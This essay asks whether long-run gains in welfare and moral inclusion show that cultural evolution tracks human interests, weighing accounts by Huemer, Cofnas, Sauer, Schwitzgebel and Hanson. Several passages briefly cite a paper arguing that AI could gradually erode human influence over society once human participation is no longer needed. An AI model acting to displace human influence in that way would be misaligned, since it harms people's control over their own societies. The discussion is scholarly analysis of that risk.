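# Does long-run moral and welfare progress show that cultural evolution tracks human interests?

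## What it means for culture to track human interests

Over roughly the past two and a half centuries, average lifespans more than doubled, incomes rose many times over, every country outlawed slavery, and women, racial minorities and colonised peoples gained rights that governments had long refused them. Philosophers, historians and economists disagree about why. Some think cultures tend, with many setbacks, to move towards what is good for the people living in them. Others credit luck, the power of the societies that became dominant, or favourable conditions that may not last, and a few doubt that the gains are as general as the usual figures suggest. The dispute also bears on the future, because progress that came from luck gives no reason to expect more.

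In this debate, human interests are whatever makes people's lives go well: health, security, freedom and the satisfaction of their considered wants. Welfare progress is a lasting improvement in how well people's lives go. Moral progress is a lasting improvement in a society's moral beliefs, norms or treatment of others.

### How cultures evolve

Cultural evolution is change in a population's beliefs, practices and institutions as people copy and keep some of them more than others. This change need not be an improvement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, social scientists of the early twentieth century turned away from evolutionary theories partly because the theories were associated with eugenics and partly because they mistook evolution for inevitable progress through fixed stages. The field revived in the 1980s, when Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and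 then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, gave it a mathematical basis.

Cultural evolution acts on a stock of cultural variants. A variant is a belief, practice or institution that competes with alternatives for adoption, such as a bread recipe, a rule of inheritance or a way of choosing chiefs. People pick up variants from their parents, as they do genes, but also from teachers, friends, books and strangers, so culture can change much faster than bodies do. They tend to copy prestigious people and the majority of their neighbours, and they learn some kinds of content, such as news about other people's relationships, more readily than others. Copying successful people often passes on a useful skill, but it can also set off a contest in display, in which the rich build ever larger mansions much as peacocks evolved ever longer tails.

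Cultural evolution depends on which variants people keep as well as which they copy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) illustrates this with a home cook who learns dozens of recipes over the years, finds most of them too fussy or too bland, and goes on cooking a few. The cook is still making choices, because "selection" is only a name for the sorting that results when many people adopt, drop and pass on variants. People's own judgement of what is good for them may be one of the causes of that sorting.

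Selection may also operate among whole societies. If one group's customs help it to feed more people, win wars or attract imitators, the customs spread along with the group, even where they are hard on the individuals who follow them. Researchers dispute how much this has mattered. *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, by Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, defends the claim in its title, but evolutionary biologists usually reject explanations of cooperation that rest on competition between groups.

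Neither level of selection favors human welfare as such. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over society, compares cultural variants to organisms that live in a host. Some spread because they benefit the people who adopt them. Others, like parasites, spread by exploiting psychological weaknesses or by coercion, but all of them have so far needed living people to carry them.

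### Welfare, inclusion, descendants and power

"Progress" can refer to at least four things, and each can rise while another falls. The first is welfare. The second is moral inclusion, the extension of moral standing and rights to groups formerly denied them. The third is reproductive success, the number of surviving descendants a person or group leaves. The fourth is power, a society's ability to get its way against other societies by arms or wealth.

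Legal inclusion can increase faster than welfare. The United States abolished chattel slavery after the Civil War, but Blake (2012), reviewing Joshua Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, points out that many of the features that had made slavery repugnant returned once federal troops left the South and the segregationist Jim Crow system took hold. Inclusion can also spread without its supporters having more children than its opponents. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, sees no reason to think that supporters of democracy have had more children over the past two hundred years than supporters of dictatorship. Power can also grow in ways that reduce inclusion. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, describes how hierarchical, militaristic farming societies exterminated or absorbed the egalitarian foragers they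 met.

The remaining pairs can also diverge. South Koreans live past eighty on average, but in 2023 South Korean women were having about 0.7 children each, far too few to replace the population, so welfare can be high while reproductive success is low. Welfare can also be high without much power. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948 and has a tiny fraction of American power, yet its people live about as long as Americans do. In 1900 Britain, with some 40 million people, ruled an India of nearly 300 million, so power need not have much to do with numbers of descendants.

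These distinctions matter because competition between societies selects most directly for power and population size, and favors good lives only where they contribute to one or the other.

### From past improvement to future improvement

The hopeful reading of history rests on an inference with three steps:

1. The record shows improvement in how people live and in how they treat each other.
2. The improvement happened because culture favours what serves people.
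3. The same process will therefore probably continue.

Huemer makes a similar argument about moral truth rather than human interests. He surveys changing attitudes to war, torture, slavery, women's suffrage, segregation and empire, finds that they all moved in a liberal direction, and concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct. By "liberal" he means a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes gratuitous coercion. A person can reject Huemer's conclusion and still hold that culture moves towards what is good for people, because slavery is bad for slaves whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks.

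Each step can fail even if the others hold. For example, the record might show lives getting worse even in a society that readily adopts whatever helps its members, because of a plague or a century of bad harvests. The record can also overstate progress. Blake warns against judging an institution by its presence or absence "as a named thing in the world", since the name can disappear while people are still treated the same way.

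The explanation can be wrong even if the gains are real. A poor country that strikes oil may soon have clinics and schools, and its people's health will improve for reasons that have little to do with which customs they copy.

Last, the forecast can be wrong even if culture did favour what served people, because the process may have worked only under certain conditions. Kulveit and colleagues think societies have stayed fairly responsive to human wants because they could not run without human participation. Someone could accept that this responsiveness may not last while agreeing with every optimistic statement about the past.

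### Tracking as a "what if" claim

The inference explains progress by claiming that cultural evolution tracks human interests. A process tracks human interests if it tends to favour variants because they serve people, and so would have favoured different variants if those had served people better. Because this depends on what would have happened in different circumstances, a list of what did happen cannot by itself settle whether the process tracks human interests.

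Suppose a village drains a nearby marsh and fevers become rarer. Neighbouring villages notice the healthier children and drain their own marshes. Nobody involved knows that mosquitoes carry malaria, but the spread of drainage still tracks people's interests, because the neighbours would have left their marshes alone if drainage had made the children sicker. Now suppose instead that a king drains the marsh to make pasture for his cavalry, uses the cavalry to conquer the neighbouring villages, and drains their marshes too. Fevers fall by the same amount, so a historian with only fever records could not tell the two cases apart. But the king would have drained the marshes even if fevers had risen, so here the spread of drainage does not track health.

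Moral philosophy offers a model for this contrast. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) asks why people nearly everywhere judge that they should care for their children. On what she calls the tracking account, the judgement is true, and ancestors who could grasp such truths left more offspring. On the "adaptive link" account, the judgement spread because it led ancestors to look after their children, whether or not it was true. Street prefers the adaptive link account because it is simpler and clearer and explains more. We can apply the same contrast to culture by replacing "true" with "good for people".

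Asking whether culture tracks human interests, rather than moral truth, removes one difficulty. Robert Nozick proposed that a belief tracks the truth only if the believer would have given it up had it been false. Cofnas notes a serious worry about applying this test to morality. If moral truths are necessary truths, it is unclear what it would mean to ask what people would believe had cruelty been right. But whether drainage prevents fever is an ordinary fact that could have been otherwise, so it makes sense to ask what people would have done in that case.

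Cohen, a political philosopher, defends a claim of this kind about slavery. He argues that slavery was unjust because it injured slaves' well-being, autonomy and dignity, and that these same injuries helped to end it by provoking moral opposition, as well as costly resistance from the slaves themselves. Blake accepts some of this but suspects that injustice affects an institution's chances of survival so little that one can predict almost nothing from it. He points to economic inequality in the United States, which he considers unjust but which many of the people it harms support.

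Cofnas's explanation of moral change is an attack on Huemer, but it partly supports the view that culture tracks human interests. He argues that oppressed people dislike abuse and resist it when they can, and that people empathise more easily with others as their societies grow safer and richer. He offers this as a reason to doubt that liberal values spread because they are true. Yet people who resist because they are suffering are responding to their interests, and would presumably resist less if they suffered less. However, when groups with opposed interests promote opposed moral beliefs, the group with more social or political clout wins in his account. Such a process tracks the interests of those who can press them, which may leave out many people.

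In an intermediate case, welfare is a by-product. Kulveit and colleagues observe that natural selection often produces healthy, well-fed animals that feel pain as a warning against injury, because such animals leave more offspring. When health and reproduction conflict, selection favors reproduction. A culture shaped mainly by competition for power could likewise treat people well for a long time without tracking their interests, as long as doing so made the culture stronger.

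### How much a trend can prove

A long improvement is what one would expect to see if culture tracks human interests. That alone does not make it evidence for tracking, since other explanations may predict the same thing. The relevant principle is the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable given the one than given the other, and the strength of the support is the ratio of the two probabilities:

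likelihood ratio = P(trend, if tracking) ÷ P(trend, if the rival is true)

Only the ratio counts. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give the same support as 0.08 and 0.01.

The table applies this to three rival explanations, using invented numbers. "Chance" means customs change in no consistent direction. "Power" means strong societies spread their customs, including some that are good for people. "Reproduction" means variants spread by giving their holders more descendants.

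| Explanation | Probability of a two-century improvement if it is true | Likelihood ratio for tracking against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.8 | – |
| Chance | 0.1 | 8 |
| Power | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Reproduction | 0.2 | 4 |

Someone who starts with even odds between tracking and chance should move to 8 to 1 for tracking, or about 89%, after seeing the trend. If they start with even odds between tracking and power, the same trend should move them only to 1.6 to 1, or about 62%. If power would have produced the improvement with probability 0.8, the same as tracking, the ratio is 1 and the trend favours neither explanation, however steep it is. Giving the rival explanations equal weight yields an average likelihood of about 0.27 and a ratio of 3 for tracking. But the equal weights are a judgement that doesn't come from the evidence, so likelihoodists, a strict school of statisticians, refuse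 to assign likelihoods to such mixed hypotheses.

Much of Huemer's case is meant to rule out chance. He concludes that the changes he lists are not a random walk because they fit a single coherent outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. This is persuasive against chance but less so against power or imitation, because countries that copy one another are not independent trials. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, argues that the shift towards liberal values is better evidence against Huemer's moral realism than for it. According to Cofnas, Hopster thinks that societies that trade and share information will also come to share a moral outlook, and that it is partly an accident that this outlook is currently liberal. On that view, a hundred liberalising countries might amount to only a few independent observations.

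Better evidence would come from cases where the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a reform that helped people but weakened the state that adopted it, or a custom that made a state stronger but its people miserable.

### The time scale

Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and lived by foraging for nearly all of that time. Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 250. If the whole span were a single day, farming would begin 48 minutes before midnight and industry 72 seconds before.

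Most of the gains people cite fall within those 72 seconds. By Huemer's dates, the wave of abolitions took place within the past two hundred years, no country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, and women began to gain the vote around 1920. Yet he describes the liberal trend as one that has gone on for millennia and recently sped up. In Cofnas's account, by contrast, a dominant male ruled each early human band, foragers overthrew these tyrants a couple of hundred thousand years ago and lived as rough equals (adult men, at least), and hierarchy returned with farming, which may also have damaged people's health. If so, recent liberalisation is partly a return to that earlier equality.

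The gains came late, which is hard to explain if culture has always tracked human interests. Huemer argues that liberal values cannot simply be an evolutionary adaptation, because they would then have appeared long before recorded history. A similar objection applies to a process that supposedly favours what serves people, because the gains took 299,750 years to appear. Huemer's explanation for the delay in moral progress is that societies may need centuries to accumulate moral wisdom. Cofnas's explanation is that a couple of dozen foragers can overthrow a bully far more easily than peasants can overthrow a ruler with an army. Either explanation makes late improvement less surprising, but only by adding a condition, that knowledge had first to build up or that ordinary people had first to gain some means of resistance. If tracking depends on such a condition, we can forecast further progress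 only as confidently as we can expect the condition to last.

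## The case that culture moves towards human interests

Those who claim that culture tracks human interests have proposed several mechanisms to explain how it does so, and most think that more than one is at work. The mechanisms differ in whose interests they serve, so they lead us to expect different improvements.

### Copying what works

The simplest mechanism is imitation, as in the example of the villages that drained their marshes after seeing healthier children nearby. The sociologist Everett Rogers reviewed a large body of research on how innovations spread and found that people are most likely to adopt an innovation if it seems better than what they have, fits their way of life, is simple, can be tried out first and has visible results.

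Imitation serves the people who do the copying, so we would expect practices to improve fastest where the benefits are large, quick and visible. People have often been slow to take up handwashing, for example, because they can't see the illnesses it prevents. If people regularly passed over obvious improvements that they could afford and were free to adopt, that would count against the mechanism. But even if they don't, imitation explains little about reforms that benefit someone other than the adopter. For example, a planter who watches his neighbour free his slaves may notice only that the neighbour has become poorer.

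### Keeping what seems useful

The anthropologist Manvir Singh has a more general account, which he calls subjective selection. People invent or borrow ways of reaching their goals, such as catching a deer or quieting a baby, and keep those they judge to work best. Over generations this can refine a tradition that nobody planned. Singh thinks this process explains why societies with little contact have arrived at similar lullabies, hero stories and procedures for compensating the victims of a crime.

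People's judgments of what works are subjective, so a practice can spread without working. Nearly all known hunter-gatherer societies have had shamans, specialists who enter trances or other unusual states to heal the sick and predict the future. Singh finds little evidence for the practical benefits that other scholars have attributed to shamans, and he thinks shamanism spreads because clients believe it works. Most fevers pass without treatment, so a healer who drums over the patient will usually seem to have succeeded, and clients would keep paying even if drumming did nothing.

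Subjective selection therefore tracks perceived interests, which is weaker than tracking real ones. Perceived and real interests coincide when people can easily tell whether something works, as with a spear, but diverge when results are slow, random or hard to trace to a cause.

Culture can also diverge from human interests because people's goals are themselves bad for them. *Subjective selection needs socially transmitted goals and culturally evolving problems*, a commentary on Singh's theory, argues that people learn many of their goals from their culture. A Chinese mother who bound her daughter's feet to secure her a good marriage may have been right that it would work, but the daughter suffered because their society made crippled feet a condition of marrying well. Subjective selection serves the goals of whoever gets to choose, and Singh himself accepts that social institutions depend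 partly on who has power over whom.

The theory predicts that people will use a practice less if they come to think it less effective, even if its real effect has not changed. The theory would be less plausible if people kept up burdensome practices that they considered useless and were free to abandon.

Another commentary objects that Singh's theory leaves out moral progress. People who keep the customs that serve their own goals have little reason to extend rights to outsiders or give up cruel punishments. The commentary calls moral progress a "counter-attractor", a force that draws societies away from the customs self-interest would otherwise produce, and attributes it to empathy, reflection and supportive institutions. Singh could answer that relieving other people's suffering can itself be a goal, but he would then need to explain why so many people acquired that goal when they did.

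### Argument and the expanding circle

One explanation is that people may have reasoned their way to moral progress. In *The Expanding Circle*, the moral philosopher Singer (1981) starts from the altruism that humans share with other social animals, which help their relatives and sometimes those who return favours. He argues that reasoning then changed this inherited altruism, and he compares reasoning to an escalator whose top is out of sight. The people who first counted by cutting notches in sticks did not know this would lead to fractions and irrational numbers, but each step followed logically from the one before.

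He illustrates the first steps in ethics with a quarrel over nuts. A woman takes nuts that someone else gathered but lets nobody take hers. When the others ask why, "because it benefits me" will not persuade them, so she has to offer a reason the whole group could accept. She might say that great warriors deserve a larger share. The reason may be self-serving, but it commits her to giving the same share to any equally good warrior, and to taking less herself when her skill declines.

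Singer grants that a custom can be impartial in this sense, applying the same rule to everyone, and still oppress women or the poor, who often accept it. Further progress requires people to question the customs themselves, as Socrates did in Athens. Someone who accepts that she is only one member of her tribe among many can also ask why her tribe should matter more than others. Singer thinks this questioning eventually leads people to give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected, including animals.

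This mechanism could benefit those who have no power, whereas imitation and subjective selection may not. It predicts that moral concern will widen faster where people argue in public and meet strangers. In the preface to the book's 2011 edition, Singer recalls that in 1944 the economist Gunnar Myrdal credited mobility, communication and public discussion with weakening racist attitudes in America. It would count against Singer if open argument narrowed moral concern as often as it widened it, or if arguments for inclusion succeeded only when inclusion also suited the powerful.

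The theory has a gap because people can remove an inconsistency in more than one way. A slaveholder who believes that all men are equal can free his slaves, or he can decide that slaves are not fully men. The need for consistency does not determine which he will do. The historical evidence is also thin. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, examine two lines of argument for the view that moral reasoning causes moral progress and conclude that we have no idea whether it does.

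### Institutional selection

Another theory, institutional selection, does not rely on moral motives. It holds that rights and schooling spread because societies that free and educate their people outcompete those that do not. *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* gives the conditions for any selection between groups: groups must differ, the differences must be heritable, and they must affect which groups succeed. Countries differ in their laws and schools, and these outlast the people who set them up. Defenders of institutional selection add that free workers produce more than serfs, that open debate yields better ideas, and that citizens with a stake in their country fight harder for it. These advantages grow as an economy depends more on skill, which would help to explain why the gains came so late.

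Conquest alone would be too slow to explain the spread of abolition and voting. Joseph Soltis, working with Boyd and Richerson, used the rate at which groups died out in New Guinea to estimate that one useful custom would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by one group replacing another. Most countries abolished slavery and introduced voting within about two hundred years, so rulers must have copied their rivals. Japan is the standard example. American warships forced it to open its ports in the 1850s, and the government that took power in 1868 abolished the privileges of the samurai and built schools for commoners.

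Institutional selection benefits the state first, and ordinary people to the extent that the state needs them. The same Japanese government also introduced conscription, which peasants rioted against in 1873. Still, this differs from the case of the king who drained a marsh for his cavalry. His pasture did not depend on reducing fever, but a modern state becomes stronger partly because its people are healthy and can read. Institutional selection can therefore track the parts of welfare that make people more productive or more loyal. It gives no reason to expect good treatment for people too old or too ill to work.

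The theory predicts that rulers who live off oil or minerals will grant fewer freedoms, since they depend less on their subjects' skills. Many resource-rich dictatorships fit this prediction. Norway and Botswana do not, and China has become rich and powerful without becoming a democracy. These exceptions are compatible with a general tendency, but it would be strong evidence against the theory if unfree states outcompeted free ones for several generations.

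### Pinker's causes

The psychologist Steven Pinker combines several of these ideas in his theory of why violence declined. He thinks human nature has always included both violent and peaceful motives, and that social changes have given the peaceful ones more scope. The table lists four of the causes he gives, and he also includes the growing influence of women.

| Cause | How it is supposed to work | Who gains | What would count against it |
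|---|---|---|---|
| States | Rulers punish attackers, so attack pays less and victims have less need for revenge | Subjects, unless the state preys on them | Effective states with as much violence as stateless regions |
| Commerce | Other people become more valuable alive, as customers and suppliers | People with something to trade | Trading partners that fight each other as often as strangers do |
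| Literacy | Readers get used to seeing the world through other people's eyes | Strangers and outsiders whose lives readers learn about | Literate societies as cruel as illiterate ones of similar wealth |
| Reason | People come to treat violence as a problem to solve rather than a contest to win | Potentially everyone | Better education that mainly yields better excuses for cruelty |

A theory with this many causes is hard to refute. If violence falls while trade is collapsing, one can credit literacy instead. The causes also depend on one another. Merchants need courts to enforce contracts, and courts need literate clerks, so a society that lost one might soon lose the rest.

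### A direction without a goal

Pinker describes himself as "skittish" about historical inevitability. Sauer, a philosopher at Utrecht University, is willing to call history teleological in *Moral Teleology* (2023), a word most writers on progress avoid. Teleology explains things by the ends they move towards, and critics usually take it to require a God or a world spirit that steers history. Sauer thinks these critics confuse being goal-driven, where a fixed end determines the course of history, with being goal-directed, where history merely tends to move in a particular, non-arbitrary direction, much as a river runs downhill without aiming at the sea. He defends only the second, weaker idea. He doesn't expect a final state of perfection or claim that progress is guaranteed, and he accepts that some societies never start to improve and that others slide back.

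Sauer's explanation begins with people finding better ways to stay safe and fed, which makes their groups grow. Larger groups need new rules to keep strangers cooperating, and the groups that find such rules prosper. Outsiders then copy the rules or move to where they apply. Other animals also copy and migrate, but he thinks only humans do so deliberately, in search of fairer treatment or a better life for their children. He therefore considers the satisfaction of human interests one of the most important selection pressures on culture.

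This pressure need not be strong. Each generation learns the moral rules of the last one imperfectly. Some of the resulting changes are random, but Sauer thinks the rest lean slightly towards improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of changes make things better, 45% make them worse, and all are the same size. After 100 changes, a society would have about a 13% chance of being worse off than when it began. After 1,000 changes, the chance would be below 0.1%. A weak bias can allow long declines and still make improvement almost certain eventually, provided the bias never weakens and no single disaster is large enough to outweigh it.

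Sauer's main example is the code of law that the German town of Magdeburg gradually developed after traders settled there in 965. By 1038 other communities had begun to copy it, and over the following centuries more than 80 cities adopted Magdeburg's charter and institutions. Under Magdeburg Law, a court could no longer hold a man responsible for a murder his son had committed. Sauer points out that this was fairer and also deterred crime better, since murderers could no longer shift the penalty onto their relatives. But the cities copied the rules as a package, so they may have wanted Magdeburg's trade and accepted its rules on murder as part of the package. Cities that adopted only the commercial rules, or only the others, would be better evidence of what cities wanted.

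Sauer says that we should see fairly steady improvement, with setbacks, in more and more societies if he is right, and a more or less random drift between better and worse periods if he is wrong. He thinks the record shows the improvement. That is evidence against chance as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out that powerful societies spread their customs. Sauer also requires progress to be systematic rather than lucky, but one case he mentions looks like luck. Violent crime in the United States fell after 1993, apparently in part because the government had restricted lead, which impairs impulse control, in petrol and paint in the 1970s.

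Sauer also expects progress to come in S-shaped bursts that start slowly, speed up and level off. A society may then begin another burst or decline. This explains the long wait for progress before modern times, but it makes the theory harder to test, because stagnation, rapid progress and decline are all consistent with it. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a long decline among people who could see better arrangements elsewhere and were free to copy them or leave.

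### Is the judgement circular?

Critics object that judging the past by our own standards guarantees that the present looks better. Sauer replies that we also judge old mathematics and technology by present standards, yet few people conclude that progress in those fields is an illusion. He adds that old and new moralities are more closely related than the rules of two different games. If a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players, they would have no good reason to look down on chess. But suppose that chess had suited some players and made many others miserable, and that the unhappy ones campaigned for a few poker-like rules. If more people were content after each change, and a neighbouring society of backgammon players chose to copy the new rules, the chess players would have learned something from experience.

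The reply works only if history resembles the second story. If the poker players had conquered the chess players and taught poker to their children, the children would have found poker just as natural. So to answer the charge of circularity, Sauer has to show that people adopted the new rules because they were better off under them, which is the point in dispute.

Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, criticises the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, who wants to define progress as a process of learning rather than by listing particular improvements. He sees nothing inherently wrong with identifying improvements directly. The direct approach is most convincing for basic interests. Parents in any century would have counted it as an improvement if fewer of their children died.

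### Convergence on moral truth

Huemer, unlike Sauer, believes that moral progress requires moral facts. He argues for this in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* by ruling out other explanations. Genetic change is too slow to explain a shift in racial attitudes that took a few decades. A genetic tendency to become liberal once rich and secure does not fit the aristocrats of the past, who were both and still oppressed everyone else. If slavery ended because it did not suit industrial economies, Huemer says, it is a remarkable coincidence that other causes were turning people against torture, conquest and the exclusion of women at the same time.

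Huemer thinks moral truth explains the whole pattern, and compares ethics with science. Ancient Egyptians described the Earth as the child of Sky and Moisture, and the Iroquois held that a muskrat had piled up the continents on a turtle's back. Astronomers in Egypt, Japan and Venezuela now agree on how the Earth formed because they have access to the same evidence. If people can also recognise moral truths, however imperfectly, we should expect early disagreement followed by slow convergence. Moral truths can affect events only through people who recognise them and act on what they know. Huemer believes people recognise these truths by reason, as they do the truths of mathematics.

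Huemer takes equal respect for persons to be part of moral truth, so moral truth of this kind would serve everyone equally. His theory predicts that societies will converge on liberal values even when they have little contact with one another. It would count against his theory if societies converged only under foreign pressure, or if isolated societies became less liberal as they gained knowledge.

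Huemer does not rule out every alternative explanation. He treats the economic explanation of each reform as separate, but institutional selection could explain many of them together, since a state that needs skilled and willing workers has reasons to free slaves, educate girls and consult its citizens. Security could also make people more liberal without a special gene, because frightened people may have less attention to spare for strangers. The comparison with science is also weaker than it looks, because astronomers can test a theory by predicting an eclipse, while moral philosophers have no equivalent test.

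Sauer accepts Huemer's description of a coherent liberal trend and uses it as evidence for his own theory, but he denies that it shows convergence on moral truth. In his view, people in all cultures and periods have shared most of their basic values, so there was never a deep disagreement to resolve. If he is right, the changes were mainly in whom people included and what their institutions could deliver, and human interests could explain those changes without any appeal to moral facts.

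## The case that apparent progress is drift, power or hindsight

Huemer and Sauer both treat the spread of liberal values as a fact that needs explaining. Some sceptics think it is partly an illusion, because people in any age would see the past as moving toward their own values. Others accept that values became more liberal but attribute the change to who held power. The economist Robin Hanson has a theory that several changes people now admire are signs that culture has lost its ability to correct itself.

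### The view from the end of a random walk

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines that a culture's morality consists of 26 values, each scored from −1 to +1. A society that highly values racial equality might score +0.8 on that value, while one that thinks people should favour their own race might score −0.3. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, each value moves up or down at random, with no tendency towards anything better. People approve of whatever values they end up with and find earlier ones inferior.

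A little algebra shows how much progress such people would think they saw. Take one value and ignore the limits at −1 and +1 for now. Suppose that at each step it changes by a random amount, e, which averages zero, has variance s² and does not depend on earlier changes. The difference between today's value and the value k steps ago is the sum of the changes in between:

today's value − value k steps ago = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ

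Squaring the sum gives k squared terms, each of which averages s², and cross terms such as 2e₁e₂, which average zero because the changes are independent. So:

expected squared distance = k·s²

The total for all 26 values is 26·k·s², so the distance grows with k whatever today's values are. The table gives the results for a single value, assuming each step takes a decade and s is 0.05 (an invented figure).

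| Years before today | Steps (k) | Expected squared distance | Typical distance (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 250 | 25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If values change at random, anyone who measures moral quality by closeness to today's values would still see a thousand years of steady improvement. A judge from a thousand years ago, using the values of their own time as the standard, would see steady decline in the same history. Whig history, which presents the past as progress towards the writer's own present, would therefore seem convincing in every century.

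But values can't go past −1 or +1, so the distance eventually stops growing. If values bounce back from these limits, the distance levels off at about 0.8 on average, and all very ancient societies should look about equally bad. The limits can also create a trend without any preference for better values. The essay *The Narrowing Circle* cites the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who compared evolution to a drunkard's walk. A drunkard who starts at a wall and staggers at random tends to get farther from it, because he can't walk through it. Life may have become more complex in the same way, because it started out about as simple as it could be. Similarly, if nearly every society in 1700 accepted slavery, attitudes to slavery could move in only one direction.

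Schwitzgebel nonetheless sees some reason to think history has a moral arc. Many cultures once celebrated wars of conquest, which most people now condemn even where governments still wage them. Parts of the Bible appear to celebrate mass killing, which is now widely considered one of the worst crimes. Women's rights, workers' rights and self-government have more support than they used to across very different cultures. An optimist could explain these changes by education, contact between cultures and a long record of moral and religious thought, which together let societies test and slowly correct their ideas.

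He also proposes a test that does not depend on whether we like the present. If there is a moral arc, some values should be magnetic, meaning that cultures that start near them stay there and cultures that start far away move towards them, with some backsliding. If moral change is a random walk, no value is hard to leave, and a trend in one culture is as likely as not to run the other way in another. The test would need a survey of moral values in many cultures over several centuries or more, which he thinks would be difficult to do well.

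A reader of the post pointed out that a random walk can have momentum, so a value that has been rising is likely to keep rising. Such a walk looks purposeful even though chance set its direction in the first few steps. Schwitzgebel agrees, so he thinks comparing cultures may be a better test than following one culture over time. Suppose ten societies each have an even chance of moving up or down on some value. If they are isolated from one another, the probability that all ten move the same way is 1 in 512. If eight of them copy the other two, it is 1 in 2.

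History could have a real direction that is not a moral one. After the philosopher François Kammerer objected that the two theories leave out other possibilities, Schwitzgebel added "Capitalist Dominance", which would give history a direction of this kind.

Hindsight cannot explain gains that earlier generations already wanted, such as fewer deaths in childhood. It also isn't enough to make people believe in progress, since they sometimes think the past was better. Schwitzgebel mentions the perennial complaint that the young fall short of some ideal past, and the Greek poet Hesiod described history as a decline from an age of gold to an age of iron.

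### Norms that follow power

In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) accepts that societies have converged on liberal values but disputes Huemer's inference that they did so because those values are true. He first objects that standard models of cultural evolution assume people choose whom to copy, when in fact rulers and majorities often impose norms by force or authority. For example, when a king bans a practice on pain of death, his subjects' preferences about whom to copy hardly matter.

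Cofnas illustrates the problem with an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. In each of 30 rounds, players chose between a group whose members could pay to punish or reward one another and a group without these powers, then decided how much to contribute to a common fund. Most players at first chose the group without punishment, but contributions there soon collapsed and nearly everyone switched. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich took this to demonstrate cultural group selection, since the players had failed to foresee which institution would earn them more. Cofnas replies that foragers could seldom choose whether to live under punishment, and that the experiment prevented players from deciding anything together. When Elinor Ostrom and colleagues let two groups talk before playing a similar game, both quickly agreed on a strategy and on fines for breaking it, and they earned about 95% of the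 maximum return.

Cofnas, following the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, thinks majorities in foraging bands made rules in much the same way. They required hunters to share large game, and no nomadic foragers on record let one adult man give direct orders to another. On this account, kindness and sharing became moral norms because most people wanted them and together were stronger than any bully.

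Cofnas believes that self-protection also drives liberal reform in modern states, which would explain why groups often win rights for themselves and then deny them to others. The American colonists declared that all men are created equal while keeping slaves. An enslaved woman named Bett heard the Massachusetts constitution read in public in 1780, sued for her freedom citing its words about equality, and won. The men who led the French Revolution proclaimed the rights of man but banned women's clubs in 1793. Cofnas asks why, if the colonists and revolutionaries had recognised a moral truth, they did not apply it to slaves and women.

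Cofnas makes a similar point against the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, who argue that people become more inclusive when outsiders stop seeming dangerous. He says men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men took them for a hostile tribe or a source of disease.

Cofnas's and Huemer's theories both predict convergence, so the evidence for choosing between them has to come from how reforms happened and whom they helped. If moral insight drives reform, values should change before behaviour does, but if people mainly lack the means to protect themselves, behaviour can improve while values stay the same. Cofnas notes that the American murder rate fell by about half after the 1990s, though nobody thinks Americans came to disapprove of murder more strongly. He also cites a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people known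 for constant warfare, who said "We are tired of fighting" but did not trust his enemies to keep a truce. The warrior needed someone to enforce a peace, which a moral discovery would not have provided.

The treatment of foreigners also supports Cofnas's view. If people were coming to recognise that everyone matters equally, their concern should extend to foreigners. Yet in a 2017 poll of likely American voters, 57% thought their government spent too much on foreign aid, which takes less than 1% of the federal budget, and only 6% thought it spent too little.

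Growing concern for animal welfare in many countries is the best counterexample to an explanation based on power alone, because animals cannot protest, strike or vote. Cofnas attributes much of the wider concern for others to the empathy that safer societies encourage. Since he regards empathy as a product of natural selection, he can still deny that people are detecting moral truths, but relying on empathy leaves less for power to explain.

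Reform driven by power still serves the interests of people strong enough to press for them. But if rulers no longer had to fear these people, reform would weaken, no matter how much the people suffered.

### How selection could stop working

Hanson's theory concerns the forces that originally kept cultures viable. He argues in *Our Big Oops* that cultural evolution is humanity's "superpower" and that modern societies have accidentally broken it. In an interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Cultures in one region grow and multiply, while those outside it shrink and disappear. The region moves as technology and other conditions change, and the cultures also wander at random. Enough cultures must stay inside the region for their offshoots to replace those that disappear. The table compares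 1700 with the present on the four conditions he considers important.

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, and a single elite culture above them |
| Selection | Wars, famines and epidemics destroy struggling cultures | Cultures hardly ever die, and mainly differ in birth rates |
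| Change in surroundings | World population doubles about every 1,000 years | World economy doubles in under 20 years |
| Change in norms | Too slow for one generation to notice | Fast, as activists campaign for large reforms |

Hanson thinks technology and business practices still evolve well, because one firm can try something new and others can copy it. He worries about norms that individuals cannot vary on their own, such as laws on marriage or organ sales. Those norms can compete only if whole societies differ.

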